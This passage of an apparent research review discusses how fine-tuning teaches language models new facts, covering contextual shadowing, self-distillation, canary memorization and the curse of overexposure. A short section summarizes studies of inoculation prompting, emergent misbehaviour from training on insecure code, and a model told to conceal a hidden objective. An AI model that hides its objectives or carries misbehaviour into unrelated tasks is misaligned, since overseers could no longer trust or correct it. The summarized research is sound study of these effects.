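| Fine-tuning, limited forgetting | 36.3 | 76.7 | 45.2 |
| DiSC, limited forgetting | 44.2 | 77.7 | 44.3 |

Under the same limit on forgetting, DiSC beat fine-tuning on the news questions by 4 to 11 points across four models. Training on rephrasings helped two of the models by about two points and made the other two worse, which is consistent with the weak results for paraphrases on New News. DiSC would be hard to apply to New News, where most items are only a sentence or two long.

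In these experiments, the 7B model lost only 4.8 points on instruction-following with LoRA, compared with 14.9 when fine-tuning changed all the weights. Park and colleagues credit Self-QA with preserving general abilities, but they used LoRA throughout, so LoRA may be part of the reason.

Self-QA and DiSC both train on text that exists before training starts. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) instead trains the student on its own attempts. The student answers a question without help, and the teacher, which has an example answer in its prompt, supplies the target probabilities for each token of the student's attempt. Training can then correct the errors the student makes. The paper reports higher accuracy on new tasks and less forgetting than ordinary fine-tuning.

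*MIXSD* (2026) found a similar method inconsistent and proposes a different training target. The original model generates the target text token by token, and at each position its prompt includes the new fact with probability 1 − λ and omits it otherwise. The student then trains on this text with the ordinary loss. The idea is that training on text to which the original model assigns low probability forces harmful changes to the weights. Mixing tokens generated with and without the fact is meant to keep most of the text probable while preserving the tokens that carry the fact.

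With λ = 0, all the text comes from the model with the fact in view, much as in Self-QA. On a set of invented facts, the results for two Qwen3 models were:

| Training | 1.7B: recall of facts | 1.7B: general ability | 8B: recall of facts | 8B: general ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 56.5 | 0 | 72.2 |
| Fine-tuning | 99 | 14.3 | 100 | 46.1 |
| λ = 0 | 96 | 8.6 | 100 | 66.7 |
| λ = 0.5 | 97 | 40.3 | 97 | 72.4 |

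General ability is the average score on five standard tests. Training on self-written text alone protected the larger model's general ability fairly well but did not help the smaller model, which needed the mixing. The benefit is reduced forgetting, since ordinary fine-tuning already gave nearly perfect recall.

A second dataset in *MIXSD* comes closer to addiplication, because it teaches invented arithmetic operations and tests them on new numbers. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, training with λ = 0.3 raised a 4B model's accuracy from 72.6% to 89.1% but lowered the 1.7B model's from 51.4% to 45.7%. Every prompt included ten solved examples of the operation, so this test doesn't show whether the rule was available from the weights alone.

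The same experiments support the suspicion that naive fine-tuning damages models as well as failing to teach them. When the 1.7B model's prompt contained the trained facts along with others, its accuracy fell from 100% before ordinary fine-tuning to 9% after it, an extreme case of the curse of overexposure. The 4B model, however, improved on this test from 84% to 96%. After training on a larger set of facts, almost all of the 1.7B model's errors on a general knowledge test were of two kinds. In 50.7% of them, the response to an unrelated question included invented names from the training data, and in 48.0% it was a short, template-like reply without reasoning. With mixed training text, these two kinds made up at most 3.4% and 0.6% of the errors.

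## Contextual shadowing: how news in the training prompt blocks learning

In Sys2-FT, the model has the news in its prompt while it writes the training text, but not while it trains on that text. Park and colleagues also tried leaving the news in. They placed a context prefix before each replay element: a short exchange in which the user asks about the topic and the assistant states the news. For the addiplication item, the two training formats compare as follows:

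| Part of the conversation | Replay element alone | With the context prefix |
|---|---|---|
| Opening exchange | None | The user asks about addiplication, and the assistant gives its definition, (x + y)·y |
| Question | What is the addiplication of 2 and 5? | The same |
| Answer | Written reasoning that ends in (2 + 5)·5 = 35 | The same |

Both models then answer the test questions without the news. The 14B Qwen model trained with the prefix learned almost nothing from its Self-QA data. This contextual shadowing also occurred with paraphrases and implications, and at all six model sizes, although the smallest models and those trained on paraphrases learned little even without the prefix.

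The result is surprising because the prefixed conversations contain everything in the plain ones, plus the news. The loss covers the assistant's turns, so the model is also trained directly to state the news. Naive fine-tuning provides the same training but helps little with these questions. The remaining question is why the worked answers stop helping when the news comes before them.

### A weak learning signal

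Park and colleagues suggest that the model can already predict the answer from the news in its prompt, so training on the answer changes the model little. Suppose the correct next token has a probability p of 0.02 without the news. The loss, −log p, is then 3.91, and its derivative with respect to that token's logit, p − 1, is −0.98. If the news raises p to 0.98, the loss is 0.02 and the derivative is −0.02, which is 49 times smaller in magnitude.

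In the worked answer above, the formula is the part that is hard to predict without the news. Once the model has written (2 + 5)·5, it can get 35 by ordinary arithmetic, whether or not it has seen the news. The plain format therefore puts much of the training signal on the tokens that express the definition, but the prefix makes those tokens easy to predict.

The effect should be especially strong for text that the model wrote itself. Imagine a model that picks each token at random according to its own probabilities and then trains on the result with the same prompt. It picks token v with probability P(v), and the derivative for that token's score is then P(v) − 1. Otherwise the derivative is P(v). The average is

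P(v)·(P(v) − 1) + (1 − P(v))·P(v) = 0

so the pushes cancel out. The prefixed runs come close to this case, because each model wrote its replay elements with the news in its prompt and then trained on them with the news in view again. The match isn't exact, since the prompts differ in wording and Park and colleagues used a sampling temperature of 0.4, which favours likely tokens. In terms of context distillation, the prefix gives the student the teacher's context and leaves almost nothing to distill. This could also explain why shadowing appears in small models that use the news poorly: they can still predict their own text.

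### Reading the prompt, or an unfamiliar format

Another possible explanation is that the remaining signal teaches the model to look for the answer in the prompt, which doesn't help when the news isn't there. More training would then strengthen this reliance on the prompt, whereas with a merely weak signal it would slowly teach the fact.

A simpler possibility is a mismatch between training and test. In the prefixed model's training data, questions always follow an exchange about the news, but at test time the question comes first. The model might have learned the news and still fail to use it in the unfamiliar format. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) reports an example of this kind of failure in subliminal learning, where a student model picks up a trait from another model's seemingly unrelated output. The effect weakened or disappeared when the system prompt, the standing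 instruction at the start of a conversation, differed between training and testing.

Park and colleagues do not report training with an irrelevant prefix, such as a news item on another topic. If such a prefix also blocked learning, the format mismatch would be the likely cause. If the model learned normally, the content of the original prefix would have to be the cause, either because it weakens the training signal or because the model learns to rely on the prompt.

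### Codes that models copy but do not remember

Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking the Secret Code*, ran a cleaner version of the comparison at OpenAI. They studied canaries, invented secrets that auditors plant in training data to test whether a model memorizes them. In one experiment, they fine-tuned the open model GPT-OSS-20B to classify bank customers' queries and planted 64 records, each with a customer's name and a random four-digit code. The target response always included the code. The training prompt either contained the code too or had "[redacted]" in its place. The test prompt never contained the code.

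To detect even faint memories, they ranked all 10,000 possible codes by the probability the model gave them. If the correct code has rank r, its exposure is

exposure = log₂ 10,000 − log₂ r

A code ranked first has the maximum exposure, 13.29, and one ranked in the middle, as is typical when the model knows nothing about the code, has an exposure of about 1. Median exposure reached the maximum by 16 appearances when the code was not visible in the training prompt, but was still below 1.2 after 64 appearances when it was.

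The contrast was even larger for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that also processes images and had to type a longer code when given a screenshot. With the code hidden, median exposure reached the maximum for this task, 14.29, after four appearances. With the code visible, it was 1.39 after 128 appearances. When Schwarzschild and colleagues put a different code in the prompt, the models trained on visible codes copied it 100% of the time in the banking task and 91.2% of the time in the screenshot task. This is consistent with a habit of reading the code from the prompt, but pretrained models can already copy from a prompt, so the result doesn't show that fine-tuning created the habit.

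In the screenshot task, they also disguised the code in the prompt by reversing the order of characters, shifting each character along the alphabet or the digits, or doing both. After four appearances, median exposure was at most 1.9 for reversals alone and 3.05 for a shift of four places. It rose to 8.76 when they combined that shift with a reversal of all eight characters. The model memorized more when the code was harder to decode, even though the prompt fully determined the code in every case.

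This is good evidence for Park and colleagues' explanation, and it counts against a format mismatch as the main cause. Models trained on disguised codes recall far more than models trained on visible codes, even though neither group saw prompts with the code hidden during training. When the screenshot contained a binary version of the code, median exposure came close to the maximum for codes that appeared many times. However, the experiments test only recall of arbitrary codes, while New News tests whether models can draw conclusions from what they learned.

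### Context in place of knowledge

In *Information Abundance Paradox*, Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026) ran an experiment close to the missing irrelevant-prefix run. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion weights on multiple-choice questions in health, economics, law and psychology. Every training question came with eight documents, of which zero, four or all eight were from the question's field. They computed the loss only on the answer.

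Training on more relevant documents raised accuracy when the test prompt contained documents that supported the correct answer. It lowered accuracy when there were no documents, and made the models easier to mislead with documents that supported a wrong answer. Models trained on eight irrelevant documents had the same change of format when tested without documents, so the format alone can't explain the difference. But the test used new questions from the same field, so it measured how well a model answered without documents, not whether it had learned a particular fact from the training documents.

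Uzunoglu and colleagues compared the gradients in two kinds of layers to find out where the training signal goes. Attention layers move information between tokens, while feed-forward layers process each token separately, and earlier research links them to stored facts. Adding eight relevant documents to the training questions shifted the balance of the gradients towards attention, significantly so in 19 of 20 combinations of model and field. The researchers then trained models with the documents but updated only one kind of layer. Updating only the feed-forward layers gave better accuracy without documents, while updating only attention gave better accuracy with helpful documents but made the models easier to mislead. A weak training signal and a learned reliance on the prompt may therefore both contribute to shadowing.

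Context didn't always have this effect. Uzunoglu and colleagues also trained small models from scratch on four artificial tasks, varying the number of solved examples in the prompt. With more examples, the models relied on them more for operations on bits and strings, but not for arithmetic modulo 10. For a letter-shifting cipher, their reliance changed only at the longest context. The average size of the gradient fell only in the bit and string tasks, which suggests that context displaces learning when it offers an easier solution.

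*Instruction Tuning with and without Context* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) found a similar trade-off in general instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow many kinds of requests. Models trained with relevant text in the prompt attended more to such text and relied less on knowledge in their weights. An earlier version, *Context-Informed Grounding Supervision* (2025), reports results for models trained on 29,000 examples. When the test prompt included relevant text, a Qwen2.5 model trained with context averaged 66.5% accuracy on 11 datasets, compared with 60.2% for one trained without context. When the text was missing, models trained with context did about as well as the others or worse.

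That version also tested computing the loss on the context as well as the response. The model then answered better without context but made less use of context when it was available. Park and colleagues also computed the loss on the context prefix, and shadowing still occurred, probably because most of their questions need more than recall. Lee and colleagues recommend keeping two models, one trained with context and one without, and choosing between them based on whether the prompt contains relevant text. This worked better than a single model trained on both kinds of data.

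### Training prompts that ask for a trait

The same principle appears in research on behaviour. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers that were all written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompt included the sentence "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered ordinary requests in English, though often still in capitals. The prompt had already made the Spanish predictable, so training did less to make Spanish the model's default.

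Tan and colleagues included the kind of control that New News lacks. They trained models on code with hidden security flaws, which can also make a model misbehave in unrelated conversations. A training prompt that described the model as malicious reduced this wider misbehaviour, and so did one that mentioned subtle errors in its code. A prompt with almost the same wording but no mention of errors did not, and neither did a meaningless string.

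In another experiment, they first taught Qwen2.5-7B that an assistant named Alice writes in capitals and one named Bob writes in Spanish. Training prompts that relied on this association could then make the model learn the trait less strongly, but they had no such effect on a model that hadn't learned the association. The prompts' format can't easily explain this difference, which fits the idea that a prompt blocks learning only if it lets the model predict the response.

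The trait doesn't always disappear, though. A test prompt such as "You write insecure code" could still bring out the wider misbehaviour in models trained this way. Likewise, a shadowed model might have learned some of the news even if a bare question doesn't bring it out.

Predictability doesn't explain every case. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained GPT-4.1 to admit factual mistakes and then tested whether it would also admit to a hidden objective that its prompt told it to conceal. A training prompt that instructed the model to admit mistakes weakened this generalization, and in two of four tasks the model revealed no details. A broader prompt about uncompromising honesty strengthened it in two of the four. A prompt that forbade admissions raised the number of revealed details in only one task, even though it should have made the training answers most surprising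 and so had the largest effect. Li and colleagues conclude that controlling generalization with prompts will probably require tuning them case by case.

### When context helps training

Some methods add context to training to improve learning. *Teaching LLMs How to Learn with Contextual Fine-Tuning* (2025) puts short instructions about how to approach the material before specialist text, for example on medicine. The instructions contain none of the facts in the text, so they don't make those facts easier for the model to predict. The paper also tested misleading instructions, including one that described the medical information after it as incorrect. A 7B model trained with misleading instructions scored 2.57% lower than one trained with helpful ones, but models trained with misleading instructions still did better than models trained on the text alone. Part of the benefit therefore seems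 not to depend on what the instructions mean.

Zhu, Panigrahi and Arora (2025) studied what they call context-enhanced learning, which is much closer to New News. They trained models on an artificial translation task with the necessary phrasebooks in the prompt, but did not compute the loss on the phrasebooks. The rules in the prompt helped determine the answer, much as the definition of addiplication does. But Zhu et al. randomly left out parts of the phrasebooks during training, and the models learned to translate without them.

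The difference in outcome probably comes from this withdrawal. Examples that include all the rules can teach the procedure, and examples that omit a rule have a high loss unless the model has that rule in its weights. In Park and colleagues' prefixed runs, the news preceded every replay element, so no answer depended on the weights alone. Removing the prefix from a growing share of the conversations would be easy to test. It might restore the learning, but it might not do better than having no prefix at all.

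### Textbooks and pretraining

Park and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that shadowing could also affect training on ordinary documents. A textbook often defines a term and then applies it, so the definition could make the later applications predictable and leave the model little to learn from them.

Shadowing may be weaker in pretraining than in New News. A real concept appears in many documents, and some of them use it without defining it. Textbooks are also written by people, so the model predicts them less well than its own output, even with the definition in context. Finally, shadowing requires a model that can already use its context. Schwarzschild and colleagues note that a randomly initialized model might memorize even a code that appears in its context, because it hasn't yet learned to copy. If so, shadowing would be weak early in pretraining and grow later.

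The closest evidence comes from Uzunoglu and colleagues, who pretrained models of 20 to 750 million weights on 10 billion tokens from long books. They varied only the context window, the length of text the model processes at once. Scores on questions without supporting text rose as the window grew to about 2,048 tokens, then fell. Shadowing would produce this pattern, but a longer window has other effects besides making more definitions visible. The best window length also seems to depend partly on the length of the test items.

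They offer a theoretical argument as well. Let I_k(ρ) be the least information about a task that the weights must hold to keep the expected error at or below ρ, given a context of k tokens. For any longer context m,

I_m(ρ) ≤ I_k(ρ)

because a model with more context can ignore the extra tokens and do what the other model does. The inequality shows that the weights can hold less when the context is longer, but not that training will actually find such a solution.

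A direct test would be to train models on the same chapters, with each definition either in the same context window as its applications or in a separate one. The DiSC method of Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal avoids the problem because the student model trains on a sentence without the preceding ones in its context.

### The curse of overexposure

Shadowing occurs when context interferes with fine-tuning. Fine-tuning can also interfere with a model's use of context, an effect called the curse of overexposure. During training in the events domain, for example, the 7B model got better at answering questions without the news in its prompt, but worse at answering them with it.

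Park and colleagues hypothesize that too much exposure to the news damages the parts of the network that carry out in-context learning, but they acknowledge that their experiments cannot identify the cause. A conflict between the prompt and the weights seems an unlikely cause, because both contain the same news. Another plausible explanation is that training damages the model's ability to follow the answer format. Counting how many of the failed responses lack an "Answer:" line would be an easy first check.

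Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2025) describe a related effect in instruction tuning in *Context-Parametric Inversion*. As training proceeds, models first rely more on the text in their prompts and then less, which matters most when that text contradicts what they already know. In New News, by contrast, the use of context first declines and then often recovers. The training data also differs, since Goyal and colleagues used general instruction data rather than one repeated set of facts.

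The training loss could cause this kind of decline through the same mechanism as shadowing. If the weights already predict an answer, the training signal is weak and does little to teach the model to use the prompt. This could happen with instruction data that repeats what a model knows. It can't directly explain the curse of overexposure in ordinary Sys2-FT, because the prompts in those training conversations don't contain the news, so the model isn't trained to ignore it.
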